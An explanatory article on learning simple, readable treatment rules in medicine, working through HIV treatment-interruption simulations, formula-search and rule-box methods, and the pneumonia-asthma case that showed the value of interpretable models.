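# Simple learned treatment rules in medicine, and how clinicians can check them

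## What a learned treatment rule is, and the HIV example

A treatment rule assigns a treatment to a patient based on what clinicians know at the time of the decision. Guideline committees have long written such rules by hand. An algorithm can also learn one by using past patients' records, or the output of a simulation, to find the rule that scores best on some measure of success. Computer scientists call the result a policy. A learned rule may be a single line of arithmetic or have many thousands of branches. The difference matters to a doctor or hospital committee deciding whether to use the rule, because they can read the single line, though reading it may not tell them much about its effect on patients.

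### State, action, reward and value

A 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure sees her doctor every three months. At each visit the doctor knows that day's reading, her kidney function, which tablets she takes, and that the last drug made her ankles swell. Together these make up the state. The doctor then leaves the treatment unchanged, raises a dose or adds a second drug, and that choice is the action.

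For an algorithm to compare rules, someone must also score each quarter. The score might add one point for three months with blood pressure in range, subtract half a point for a bad side effect and subtract fifty for a stroke. This score is called the reward. Engineers often reverse its sign and call it a cost, which they minimise. The value of a rule is the total reward per patient, averaged over many patients like her, if the rule guided their care. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that learn a rule for repeated decisions by maximising that total over time. The total matters more than the next quarter's score because a drug that causes swollen ankles this spring may prevent a stroke in ten years.

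Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024), in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, give a standard formal version. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value v(s) is the expected sum of rewards for a patient who starts in state s and is treated according to π, and the overall performance J(π) is the average of v(s) over the starting states. They treat the reward as known because researchers often specify it themselves. The fifty points for a stroke are therefore somebody's judgement, and how meaningful a rule's value is depends on such judgements.

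An interpretable rule is one that a person can read in full and apply by hand, for example "If the upper reading exceeds 140 at two visits in a row, add a second drug." An opaque model (a neural network or a large set of decision trees, for instance) takes the same inputs but reaches its recommendation in a way that a person cannot follow. Software can add a separate, after-the-fact explanation of the output, such as a ranking with kidney function at the top. But a doctor still cannot work out from the ranking what the model would recommend if the patient's kidneys were slightly better.

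### HIV and the idea of stopping treatment

HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus, infects and destroys CD4 T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. Without treatment, the infection usually leads to AIDS, when the body can no longer contain illnesses that a healthy immune system controls. Two blood tests track the infection. The CD4 count is the number of CD4 T cells per microlitre (cubic millimetre) of blood. Most adults without HIV have a count between 500 and 1,500, according to aidsmap's *What is the normal CD4 count for someone taking HIV treatment?*, and a person with HIV whose count is below 200 has AIDS. The viral load is the number of copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre of plasma. *CD4 and Viral Load*, an archived American clinical guide, gives 40 to 75 copies as the lowest level that tests generally detect.

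The example uses two classes of drug. Reverse transcriptase inhibitors stop the virus from converting its RNA into DNA, which it must do to take over a cell. Protease inhibitors act later in the viral life cycle, blocking the cutting of viral proteins so that an infected cell releases fewer infectious particles. Combinations of such drugs can keep the virus below the limit of detection for years, but they do not clear it, because HIV persists in resting CD4 cells.

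The decision about when to start HIV treatment once followed a threshold rule. *Types of Lab Tests*, an archived page of the American site AIDS.gov, advised patients to consider treatment when their CD4 count was 350 or less. WHO (2024) reports that by July 2024, 99% of countries had adopted a simpler rule, "treat all", under which treatment no longer depends on the CD4 count. According to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics*, 32.1 million of the 41.0 million people living with HIV were on treatment in 2025.

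Around 2000, lifelong HIV treatment was much harder than it is now. *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV* (Adams, Banks and colleagues, 2004) lists side effects, some of them severe, that led patients to skip doses; mutant strains that no longer responded to the drugs; high prices; and complicated pill regimens. Researchers hoped to ease these problems with structured treatment interruption, the planned cycling of patients on and off their drugs. A bolder hope was that the virus's return during a pause might stimulate the immune system, much as a vaccine does, until the body could control the virus by itself.

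One patient gave that hope a face. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Lisziewicz, Rosenberg and Lieberman (1999), in *Control of HIV despite the discontinuation of antiretroviral therapy*, described a man in Berlin who had started treatment soon after infection. As Parker, Edgar and Goulder (2025), in *Autovaccination revisited*, retell the case, the virus rebounded when he first stopped his drugs but not when he stopped again, and it stayed suppressed through two years without treatment. (Timothy Ray Brown, the other "Berlin patient", lost the virus after a stem-cell transplant, which is a different story.)

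Researchers then tried to reproduce the effect. Some stopped and restarted treatment on a fixed schedule. The Swiss-Spanish Intermittent Treatment Trial, which the case report *Emergence of Resistance to Integrase Strand Transfer Inhibitors during Dolutegravir Containing Triple-Therapy* describes, took patients off their drugs for two weeks and put them back on for eight, repeated this cycle four times, and then stopped treatment indefinitely. Others based the timing on the patient's condition. Kaufmann, Lichterfeld and colleagues (2004), in *Limited Durability of Viral Control following Treated Acute HIV Infection*, followed 14 men in Boston who had begun treatment within weeks of their first symptoms. During a pause, treatment restarted if the viral load exceeded 50,000 once, or stayed above 5,000 for more than three consecutive weeks. This is a complete treatment rule, in which the state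 is the recent run of viral loads and the action is to restart treatment or stay off it, and a nurse could apply it by hand.

The rule was easy to follow, but the results were poor. Eleven of the 14 kept the virus below 5,000 copies for at least 90 days, but only six did so for about a year and three for about two years. Later pauses lasted no longer than earlier ones. Among the 11 men who stayed off treatment for a year or more, the CD4 count fell by a median of 192 per microlitre in the first year of their longest pause. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the approach had some clinical benefit anyway, because the group was small and there were no untreated patients for comparison.

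People with long-standing infection fared no better. *Treatment Interruptions in Chronic HIV Infection* (2004) summarises a randomised trial in which Luis Montaner and colleagues compared 40 weeks of continuous therapy with three successive interruptions in 42 participants, then stopped treatment in both groups. The virus came back after a median of four weeks in the continuous-therapy group and five in the interruption group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parker and colleagues give two reasons why interest in interruptions faded. Results were mixed at best, and the large SMART study found that interruption guided by CD4 count increased the risk of opportunistic disease or death. The drugs also improved, until treatment was one well-tolerated tablet a day.

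### A patient made of six equations

The best-known computational work on interruption came before most of that disappointment. Adams and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, wrote a simulator that describes an infected person by six quantities per millilitre: healthy CD4 T cells, infected CD4 T cells, healthy macrophages (another immune cell that HIV infects), infected macrophages, free virus, and cytotoxic T cells. Six differential equations give how fast each quantity rises or falls. In the model, virus infects healthy cells, infected cells release more virus, and cytotoxic T cells destroy infected cells.

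In the model, each of the two drugs is either on or off, so there are four combinations: both, neither, or either one alone. The reverse transcriptase inhibitor cuts the rate at which virus infects CD4 cells by 70%, and its effect on macrophages is about a third as large. The protease inhibitor makes infected cells produce 30% less virus.

A choice among the four treatment options is made every five days. Adams and colleagues used that interval because clinics cannot realistically change a prescription daily, and because a daily choice for each drug over 900 days would give 2^900 × 2^900 possible schedules. Five-day blocks still left far too many schedules to search, so they fixed the schedule thirty days at a time, comparing 4,096 possible schedules at each step and never revising earlier steps. They describe the result as suboptimal for that reason.

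Without drugs, the simulated patient settles into one of two stable states, which Adams and colleagues label "unhealthy" and "healthy". A third equilibrium, in which the patient is uninfected, is unstable, and a single virus particle per millilitre is enough to move the patient to the "unhealthy" state.

| Quantity | Uninfected | "Unhealthy" | "Healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy CD4 T cells per ml | 1,000,000 | 163,573 | 967,839 |
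| The same per microlitre | 1,000 | 164 | 968 |
| Infected CD4 T cells per ml | 0 | 11,945 | 76 |
| Healthy macrophages per ml | 3,198 | 5 | 621 |
| Infected macrophages per ml | 0 | 46 | 6 |
| Free virus, copies per ml | 0 | 63,919 | 415 |
| Cytotoxic T cells per ml | 10 | 24 | 353,108 |

Dividing the CD4 figures by 1,000 converts them from cells per millilitre to cells per microlitre, the unit clinicians are used to. The "unhealthy" patient then has a count of 164, below the usual threshold for AIDS, and the "healthy" patient has a count of 968, well inside the normal range. A laboratory count would also include infected cells, which raises the 164 to 176. The "healthy" patient is not cured, and an ordinary test would still detect the virus at 415 copies per millilitre.

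The equation for the cytotoxic T cells explains how a patient can get from one state to the other. Infected cells stimulate these T cells to multiply, but a heavy infection impairs them. With the published parameter values, the equation implies that the T cells increase only while there are between roughly 80 and 1,200 infected cells per millilitre. The "unhealthy" state, with almost 12,000, is far above that range, and the "healthy" state is at its lower edge. A drug schedule succeeds in the simulator if it keeps the number of infected cells within the range long enough for the T cells to build up, after which they control the virus without drugs.

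Adams and colleagues chose the model partly because it has two stable states and so could represent both people like the Berlin patient and people whose virus returns. This means they built drug-free control into the equations, so a schedule that reaches it in the simulator is not evidence that real patients would get there too. They justified building it in partly with an early report on eight patients, five of whom had kept the virus low for some months off treatment. Those eight were in the Boston study, and Kaufmann and colleagues published its longer follow-up the next month.

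The two states also depend on the parameter values. When Adams and colleagues cut the infection rates to a tenth, the infected states disappeared. Raising the maximum birth rate of cytotoxic T cells from 0.3 to 0.4 per day made "healthy" control the only stable outcome, so such a patient would not need a specially designed treatment schedule. They concluded that one protocol may well produce different results in different people.

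### Learning a schedule from 300 simulated patients

Adams and colleagues used known equations to work out fixed drug schedules in advance. Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, wanted a rule that bases treatment on the patient's current state, and they wanted to learn it without knowing the equations. They used a set of transitions, each recording the six quantities on one day, the drugs given for the next five days, and the six quantities at the end of that period. They also assigned each five-day period a penalty that rises with the virus and with drug use and falls as cytotoxic T cells increase.

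Their algorithm, fitted Q iteration, estimates Q, the total future penalty for giving a certain drug combination to a patient in a certain state now and making the best possible choices from then on. It builds the estimate in repeated passes.

1. In the first pass, Q is just the cost of the current five days.
2. For every transition on record, the algorithm computes a target: the cost of those five days, plus 0.98 times the lowest Q that any of the four combinations offers in the state that followed.
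3. It fits a regression model that predicts these targets from eight inputs, the six quantities and the two drug switches. The fitted model becomes the new Q.
4. It returns to the second step and repeats, for 400 passes in all.

The finished rule computes Q for each of the four combinations in the patient's present state and selects the lowest.

Repeating the calculation lets the rule account for the later effects of treatment. After the first pass, giving no drugs always has the lowest penalty, because the patient's current virus and immune cell levels contribute the same amount whatever the doctor does next, and drugs only add to it. The second pass includes the patient's state five days later, so it begins to count the virus that drugs would have suppressed. By pass 400, the estimate reaches 2,000 days ahead. The factor of 0.98 discounts later penalties, so a penalty one year away weighs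 about a quarter as much as the same penalty today.

Ernst and colleagues collected 60,000 transitions from 300 patients, in ten rounds of 30. They observed each patient for 1,000 days and recorded 200 transitions. In the first round, they chose drug combinations at random. From the second round on, they followed the latest learned rule 85% of the time and chose at random otherwise. This mixture imitated doctors who already know something about good treatment, and it concentrated the data on the courses of treatment that mattered most.

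Starting from the "unhealthy" state, the final rule gives drugs with some breaks for about 380 days, then stops both drugs permanently. By then the patient is close enough to the "healthy" state to reach it without further treatment. CD4 counts end up higher and virus levels lower than with either continuous treatment or no treatment. The equations imply a course of roughly this length. Even at the most favourable level of infection, the cytotoxic T cells take about 22 days to double, and the rise from 24 to 353,108 requires nearly 14 doublings, or about ten months.

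All 300 patients were simulated, although the paper's title includes the words "clinical data". Ernst and colleagues write in the text, "Instead of actual clinical data, we have used synthetic ones", but a reader who skims may miss this because the caption under the schedule refers to "clinical data generated by 300 patients". The study tested whether the method could recover a good schedule from records like those a clinic might one day keep. The simulated patients also varied less than any real group. They all began in the same state and followed the same equations with the same parameters, so they differed only in the drugs they received.

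The simulator draws on less clinical data than Ernst and colleagues' description of it as "validated and identified from real-life clinical data" suggests. In the original paper, Adams and colleagues took most of their parameter values from two earlier models. They mark four of the twenty fixed parameters as estimates from human data and two as estimates from macaques.

Ernst and colleagues expected difficulties with real patients, because their biology varies, their records contain errors and they do not always take their tablets. The rule also needs separate counts of healthy and infected CD4 cells, which they note the technology of the time could not provide.

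The learned rule is itself opaque. Its regression step averages 50 decision trees, each grown until it cannot split the data further. With 60,000 transitions, each tree can have up to 60,000 end points, so the whole rule can have up to three million. Every recommendation requires four passes through all 50 trees. A person could trace one branch by hand, but nobody could tell from reading the rule when it stops the drugs. The figure of 380 days comes from running it.

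Researchers have kept using the simulator as a benchmark for comparing algorithms. Yu's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approach to Biological Applications*, replaced the 50 trees with XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, and found a good schedule using fewer simulated patients. In 2024, Nam and colleagues tested their methods on simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging. Others have used the same six equations to look for a one-line formula instead of a forest of trees.

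## How simple rules are learned and what simplicity costs

Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues, including Damien Ernst, who had led the work on fitted Q iteration, suspected that reinforcement learning was seldom used outside the laboratory partly because people could not read the rules it produced. In *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas* (2012), they looked for a readable rule by listing millions of short formulas and testing them on simulated patients. These index formulas give each treatment option a number, and the patient receives the option with the highest number.

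### From 18 million formulas to one

The search starts from a list of permitted symbols. A formula may use six operations that combine two quantities (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum), five that change one quantity (square root, natural logarithm, absolute value, change of sign and reciprocal), and the constants 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. It may also use facts about the patient, which differ between the two versions Maes and colleagues ran. The current-state version uses the six quantities in the HIV simulator and the two drug switches. The one-step lookahead version adds the simulator's forecast for each option, which includes the reward over the next five days and the six quantities at the end of them.

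The next step is to limit each formula to K symbols, counting every operation, constant and variable as one symbol. Maes and colleagues tried limits of five and six. The best HIV formula with lookahead was √E′ / ln(T₁′), where E′ is the predicted number of cytotoxic T cells per millilitre and T₁′ the predicted number of healthy CD4 cells. Its five symbols are the division, the square root, the logarithm and the two variables. With lookahead, there are 990,020 HIV formulas of up to five symbols and 18,452,520 of up to six. One extra symbol makes the list almost 19 times as long, so the search becomes impractical well before the formulas become too long to read.

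Many of these formulas lead to the same treatment. For example, E′, 2 × E′ and √E′ always put the four drug combinations in the same order. To find the duplicates, Maes and colleagues worked out which treatment each formula would give in a sample of patient states and grouped the formulas that gave the same treatment in every state. They kept one of the shortest formulas from each group and discarded formulas that divided by zero or took the logarithm of a negative number. This left 798,004 distinct rules, or about one for every 23 formulas.

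The grouping of formulas is only approximate. For HIV, the sample came from a region where each of the six quantities ranges from 1 to 1,000,000 per millilitre, although even an uninfected simulated patient has only 3,198 healthy macrophages. Two formulas could agree on the whole sample but disagree about patients the simulator would actually produce, in which case the search would have discarded one of the formulas.

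To find the best of the remaining rules, Maes and colleagues treated the choice as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, which people used to call one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide a limited number of plays between trying them all and going back to the ones that have paid well. Here each rule is a machine (an "arm"), and one play means simulating one patient treated by that rule. Every rule gets one play to begin with. After that, each play goes to the rule for which this sum is highest:

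average score so far + 2 ÷ number of plays so far

The second term favours rules that have been played few times. At K = 6 the budget was ten million plays, about 12.5 per rule, and the rule with the highest average score at the end won. On the HIV problem the second term can hardly have mattered, because it never exceeds 2 while good rules score in the billions, and Maes and colleagues do not mention rescaling the scores. A rule that scored poorly on its first play would therefore rarely have been played again. This probably did little harm, because the simulator itself is deterministic and most rules would score much the same each time.

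### What the HIV formula scored

Maes and colleagues scored each method over 300 decisions, or 1,500 days, starting from the "unhealthy" state, and discounted later rewards as Ernst and colleagues had. Higher scores are better. "Planning" in the table means a computer uses the simulator to try every sequence of treatments for the next few decisions, then gives the first treatment of the best sequence.

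| Method | Simulator needed at each decision? | Score (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning one step ahead | Yes | 1.911 |
| Random treatment | No | 2.193 |
| Best formula using only the current state | No | 5.232 |
| Planning five steps ahead | Yes | 2,442 |
| Planning ten steps ahead | Yes | 3,023 |
| Best formula with one-step lookahead | Yes | 3,744 |
| Fitted Q iteration | No | 4,160 |

The lookahead formula scores 10% less than fitted Q iteration and 24% more than ten-step planning, which compares about a million treatment sequences (4¹⁰) before every decision. Allowing a sixth symbol made the list of rules nearly ten times as long, but the search still returned the same five-symbol formula.

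The gap between the two kinds of formula is about 700-fold, and Maes and colleagues point to the length limit as the reason. The forecast alone cannot explain the gap, because one-step planning uses the same forecast and does worse than random treatment. The best current-state formula they found is (T₁* − T₂) × ε₁, where T₁* is the number of infected CD4 cells, T₂ the number of healthy macrophages, and ε₁ the strength of the reverse transcriptase inhibitor (0.7 if on, 0 if off). A patient gets this drug whenever infected CD4 cells outnumber healthy macrophages. The protease inhibitor does not appear in the formula, so giving it and withholding it always score the same, and the computer chooses between them at random. A five-symbol formula is too short to include both drugs and a useful description of the patient. The lookahead formula avoids this problem because the forecast already includes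 the effects of both drugs.

Allowing a sixth symbol did not improve the current-state version. Its best formula still names one drug and scores slightly lower, at 5.217 million, even though every five-symbol formula was also a candidate.

The short formula that does well is therefore easy to read but not easy to use, because someone must first run the six equations forward from the patient's current state under each of the four drug combinations. Fitted Q iteration is opaque but takes only the patient's current state as input.

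Maes and colleagues advise caution about the comparison with fitted Q iteration, because that method learned from a fixed set of recorded transitions, while the formula search could simulate as many patients as the budget allowed. They write that fitted Q iteration would probably score slightly higher with more simulations, which would widen the 10% gap.

The HIV scores also come from a single starting patient, so they don't show how the formula would treat anyone who began in a different state. Even that patient's details are uncertain. The appendix lists a starting viral load of 76,702 copies per millilitre, whereas Adams and colleagues list 63,919. Its training range for healthy CD4 cells, 13,000 to 20,000 per millilitre, excludes the test patient's 163,573. The other training ranges extend about 20% either side of the "unhealthy" values, so both limits of the CD4 range may simply be missing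 a zero.

### Other forms of short rule

A formula is one of several forms a readable rule can take. In the invented examples below, a clinic chooses between drug A and drug B.

| Form | Example | Expresses easily | Expresses badly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | A if CD4 count is at least 300 and weight at least 60 kg; otherwise B | A cut-off on one or two measurements | A trade-off in which high weight makes up for a low CD4 count |
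| Decision tree | CD4 below 300: A if under 50 years old, otherwise B. CD4 of 300 or more: A if over 60 kg, otherwise B | Different criteria for different groups | Several combinations that share conditions; trade-offs |
| Decision list | If pregnant, B. Otherwise, if CD4 is below 200, A. Otherwise, if over 65, B. Otherwise A | Exceptions, in order of priority | A line that makes sense without the lines above it; trade-offs |
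| Rule boxes | A if (aged 20–40 and CD4 200–350) or (aged 60–80 and weight 50–70 kg); otherwise B | Separate groups who benefit, including middle ranges | A slanted or curved boundary, which takes many boxes |
| Sparse linear score | A if age minus one-tenth of the CD4 count exceeds 20; otherwise B | Trade-offs between measurements | A factor whose effect reverses in some patients |

An algorithm can learn any of these forms without a simulator, from records that list each patient's characteristics before treatment, the treatment given and the outcome. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, state the three usual assumptions. First, the recorded outcome must be the one that the same treatment would produce under the new rule. Second, every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving either treatment. Third, the records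 must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Randomisation ensures the last two in a trial, but in ordinary records the third can fail with no sign of it in the data.

Rules for repeated decisions require data from many more patients than rules for a single decision. To evaluate a rule, standard weighting methods use data only from patients whose whole course of treatment happened to match it. If each decision were a coin toss between two drugs, one patient in 32 would match a given rule over five decisions.

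#### Thresholds

Si, Stephens and Moodie (2025), in *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, learned a threshold rule from ACTG 175, a randomised trial of HIV drugs in the early 1990s. They compared zidovudine plus didanosine with zidovudine plus zalcitabine in 1,043 participants. The rule gives the zalcitabine pair to patients whose CD4 count and weight both reach certain cut-offs, and the didanosine pair to everyone else. They tried CD4 cut-offs from 200 to 600 in steps of 5 and weight cut-offs from 50 to 100 kg in steps of 1, for 4,131 candidate rules in all. The best rule had cut-offs of 280 cells and 97 kg. Since few patients weigh that much, it gives almost everyone the didanosine pair.

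The cut-offs look more precise than they are. When Si and colleagues redrew the patients at random 500 times and learned the rule again each time, the middle half of the CD4 cut-offs spanned 175 cells. The estimated value of the rule barely changed, with a median of about 379 and a middle half that spanned 8. Many different cut-offs did about equally well, so the data could not show which was best. In a simulation where weight did not affect which treatment was best, their 95% confidence intervals for the weight cut-off contained the right answer in only about 30% of runs with 200 patients. A committee that receives a rule with "97 kg" in it should also ask how much that cut-off varies when the patients are redrawn.

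Their paper's main contribution is a way to use more of the data by giving partial weight to patients whose treatment differed from the rule's recommendation. This introduces a small bias that shrinks as the data grow. In ACTG 175, the method raised the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision) from 515 to 548.

#### Trees, lists and boxes

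Trees and lists both sort patients by yes-or-no conditions. A tree can branch again after either answer, while a list stops at the first condition the patient meets. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, compares trees with rule sets, which join several "and" statements with "or". Rule boxes are rule sets whose conditions are ranges. Any tree can be rewritten as a rule set, but a short rule set may require a deep tree to express it.

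Suppose a drug suits patients with healthy kidneys and detectable virus who are either under 50 or free of heart disease. A rule set can express this in two statements of three conditions each, while a tree needs four levels, one each for kidneys, virus, age and heart disease. A four-level tree can have up to 16 end points, so a committee that allows trees deep enough for this rule also allows much more complicated ones. Chiu concludes that rule sets can express more than trees while staying simple enough for people to follow.

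Tschernutter and colleagues prove that, with enough boxes and enough data, a set of rule boxes can come as close as one likes to any treatment rule with two options. This may take too many boxes for anyone to read, so their method lets the user limit the number. Searching for the boxes is hard because 1,000 patients could define up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The algorithm starts with a few boxes and adds a new one only if it would improve the solution, and they report that it handles about 1,000 patients.

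#### Sparse linear scores

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective*, learned linear scores for migraine prevention from the records of 2,190 patients in an observational study. Of these, 884 had started galcanezumab, an injected antibody, and the rest other preventive drugs. The method first estimates how much each patient would gain from one treatment over the other. It then fits a weighted sum of patient characteristics to be positive for those who would gain and negative for those who would not. Mistakes count for more in patients with more to gain. A penalty, the adaptive LASSO, pushes the weights of unimportant characteristics to zero.

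Zhang and colleagues then added characteristics one at a time, in order of importance, and estimated the value of each score. Giving everyone galcanezumab had an estimated value of 0.47. A score based on acid reflux alone reached 0.65, one with seven characteristics reached 2.11, and one with fifteen reached 3.03. The researchers suggest the seven-characteristic score for doctors who want a shorter rule, because it does "significantly better" than giving everyone the same drug.

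That reading is generous, because the 95% confidence interval for the seven-characteristic score runs from 0.50 to 3.73, and its lower end is barely above 0.47, which is itself an uncertain estimate. The study also used the same patients to choose the characteristics and to estimate the values, which tends to make longer scores look better than they are. The unit is unclear too, since the stated outcome is the proportion of patients who respond, and a proportion cannot exceed 1. The score does have one advantage over a large model, which is that anyone can see the characteristics it uses, including the fifth, whether the patient is Black.

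#### Copying an opaque model

Another way to obtain a short rule is to train an opaque model and then fit something simpler to it. Chiu's method, for example, takes a fitted model of how much each patient benefits and summarises it as a set of rules, balancing how many patients the rules cover against how much those patients benefit. The method needs the same data as the original model, and any errors in that model carry over to the rules. Chiu warns that rules covering few patients with large apparent benefits are especially likely to reflect chance, and recommends testing them on patients not used in the search.

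Pettit, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, started with a neural network that treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 12 hours the network set the doses of 11 hypothetical drugs, each of which raised or lowered the effect of one immune signalling molecule. They simplified the network in three stages and measured simulated deaths after each.

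1. They fixed a drug permanently at its highest or lowest setting if doing so reduced performance by less than 5%.
2. For the drugs that still varied, they searched for short formulas to replace the network's output.
3. They stopped any drug that the patients could do without, again allowing a 5% loss.

Mortality among the simulated patients was 55.7% without treatment and 10.3% with the original network. Holding doses constant raised it to 37.0%. It then fell to 33.0% when formulas replaced the network, and to 29.0% after the last stage, which left two formulas, three constant doses and six unused drugs. Each test used 300 simulated patients, so either four-point drop could be due to chance. The large increase came from holding doses constant, before the rule contained any formulas, so comparing only the original network with the final rule would wrongly suggest that the formulas caused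 it.

### Does a simpler rule have to perform worse?

Maes and colleagues call the "antagonism between performance and interpretability" well known, but their own results vary by problem. They tested the method on six problems they chose in advance, five of which have a published score for fitted Q iteration. The best formula with lookahead and six symbols matched fitted Q iteration on a simple left-or-right game and on balancing a bicycle, where both reached the best possible score. It scored 3% lower at driving an underpowered car up a hill, 10% lower on the HIV problem, and only about a third as high at swinging up a two-part pendulum.

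Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) give a theory that helps explain such differences in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*. When the complexity of a rule is limited, the best permitted rule may be worse than the best rule overall, and more data does not remove this loss. But the limit also makes the learned rule less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. For problems with two treatments, they show that the error from fitting chance patterns is at most proportional to d × log(n) / n, where n is the number of patient states in the data and d measures how varied the permitted rules are. With few records, a restricted rule can therefore perform better than a flexible one.

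An example of the first effect is a line of 200 positions along which a computer moves left or right. The only permitted rules have one switch point, such as "go right up to position 12, then go left". When a large reward lies near one end and a small one near the other, no such rule is ideal, and some loss always remains. When the small reward was removed and the limit on complexity stayed the same, a rule with one switch point became ideal and the loss fell to zero.

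In the same experiment, Farahmand and colleagues picked the switch point that agreed with the ideal rule at as many positions as possible. The resulting rule did badly because it matched the ideal rule where the choice hardly mattered but not where it mattered a lot. Similarly, a short rule built to copy an opaque model could match it for 95% of patients and still fail the 5% for whom the choice of treatment matters most.

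Farahmand and colleagues varied complexity directly in an HIV experiment that used the simulator of Adams and colleagues. They trained 30 trees to estimate Q and a second set of 30 to make the recommendation. They controlled the size of the trees in the second set by setting the minimum number of data points a branch needed before it could split. They tried ten minimums from 2 to 2,000, with 50 runs of each. At every setting from 2 to 100, the second set of trees did better than ordinary fitted Q iteration, by up to 24%. Performance was poor at much higher minimums, which kept the trees smaller.

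This is good evidence that restrictions don't always reduce performance, but weak evidence for readable rules, because even the best of these rules was a vote among 30 trees. Part of the gain also came from something other than simplicity, since performance had already improved at a setting of 2, which hardly restricts the trees.

Two simulations compare readable rules with flexible models. Zhang and colleagues generated patients with 20 characteristics, only two of which affected the best choice of treatment, and trained the methods on 3,000 patients at a time. Their linear score did better than a causal forest, a large collection of trees that estimates individual benefit, and about as well as R-learning, another established method, although they claim in their abstract that it beat both. They think dropping irrelevant characteristics removed noise, though the method sometimes dropped a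 relevant one. They also point out that a simple rule can be enough even when the underlying biology is complicated, because it only has to identify the better treatment. The boundary between patients who do better on one treatment and those who do better on the other can be a straight line even if the size of the benefit follows a curve.

Tschernutter and colleagues compared boxes with linear scores, decision lists, trees and a neural network on 10 simulated datasets. Of the readable forms, boxes came closest to the ideal rule, and with more boxes they equalled the neural network. Lists and trees were only slightly better than linear scores. But the test suited boxes unusually well. Each simulated patient had four characteristics between −1 and 1, and the better treatment depended on whether their product was positive or negative. Eight boxes reproduce that pattern exactly, which no linear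 score can do. The algorithms also received the true treatment probabilities and average outcomes, which someone working with hospital records would have to estimate.

With real patients the loss is harder to measure, because nobody observes how a patient would have done on the other treatment. Tschernutter and colleagues applied their method to 1,056 participants in ACTG 175 and could not calculate how far the resulting rule fell short of the best one. However, the user can state beforehand how much benefit they would give up to make the rule one box shorter, and the algorithm drops any box that adds less than that. In their example, the user would give up 25 cells per microlitre of the CD4 gain after 20 weeks, averaged over all patients.

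## Whether to insist on an interpretable rule

A committee deciding whether to accept a lower score for a shorter rule should consider three reasons Maes and colleagues give for preferring a readable one. First, researchers may be unsure of their model of the disease. Even an algorithm with strong mathematical guarantees can then produce a doubtful rule, and understanding the rule may restore some trust. Second, turning a medical problem into states, actions and rewards involves arbitrary choices, so the highest score matters less than whether the rule behaves sensibly, which is easier to establish for a formula than for a forest of decision trees. Third, treatment decisions raise ethical and political questions, which may oblige doctors to use a process that people can follow.

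The first two reasons assume that reading a rule brings its faults to light. The standard example of this happening concerns pneumonia.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

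Another method in the project learned if-then rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, the opposite of what doctors would expect. The pattern in the records was real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues describe covers medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the care that followed, so an algorithm trained on such data can link asthma to survival but cannot account for the effect of intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that made the risk look low.

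The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they dropped the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns like it they had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also given asthma a negative weight, but they could correct it by changing one number.

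Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Their new model adds separate risk scores for each of 46 characteristics and ten pairs of characteristics, and displays every score as a graph. A doctor can look at all 56 graphs before the model goes into use, though nobody would work through them by hand for each patient. The model reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so on this problem making the model readable did not make its predictions worse.

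Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When they checked, they found no patients in that range, because whoever prepared the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

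This is a success for readable models, but it depended on what the readers already knew. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. The chest pain term was less clear, and Caruana and colleagues could only recommend further investigation. Doctors would probably have missed an error that agreed with what they believed.

Reading the model also did not reveal the right number for asthma. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term treats asthma as irrelevant, but they write that patients with asthma are in much greater danger if they are not hospitalized. The records can hardly show how much greater, because so few of these patients went without prompt care.

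Whether the term is an error depends on what the model is for. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, and patients with asthma do well under that care. He also points out that such patterns give a model high accuracy on test patients. Those patients went through the same hospitals as the ones it learned from, so the mistake looks correct when the model is tested on them.

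### What reading a rule can and cannot tell

Understanding a rule can mean knowing what it does, why the algorithm learned it, or whether following it helps patients. These are easy to confuse, and each requires different evidence.

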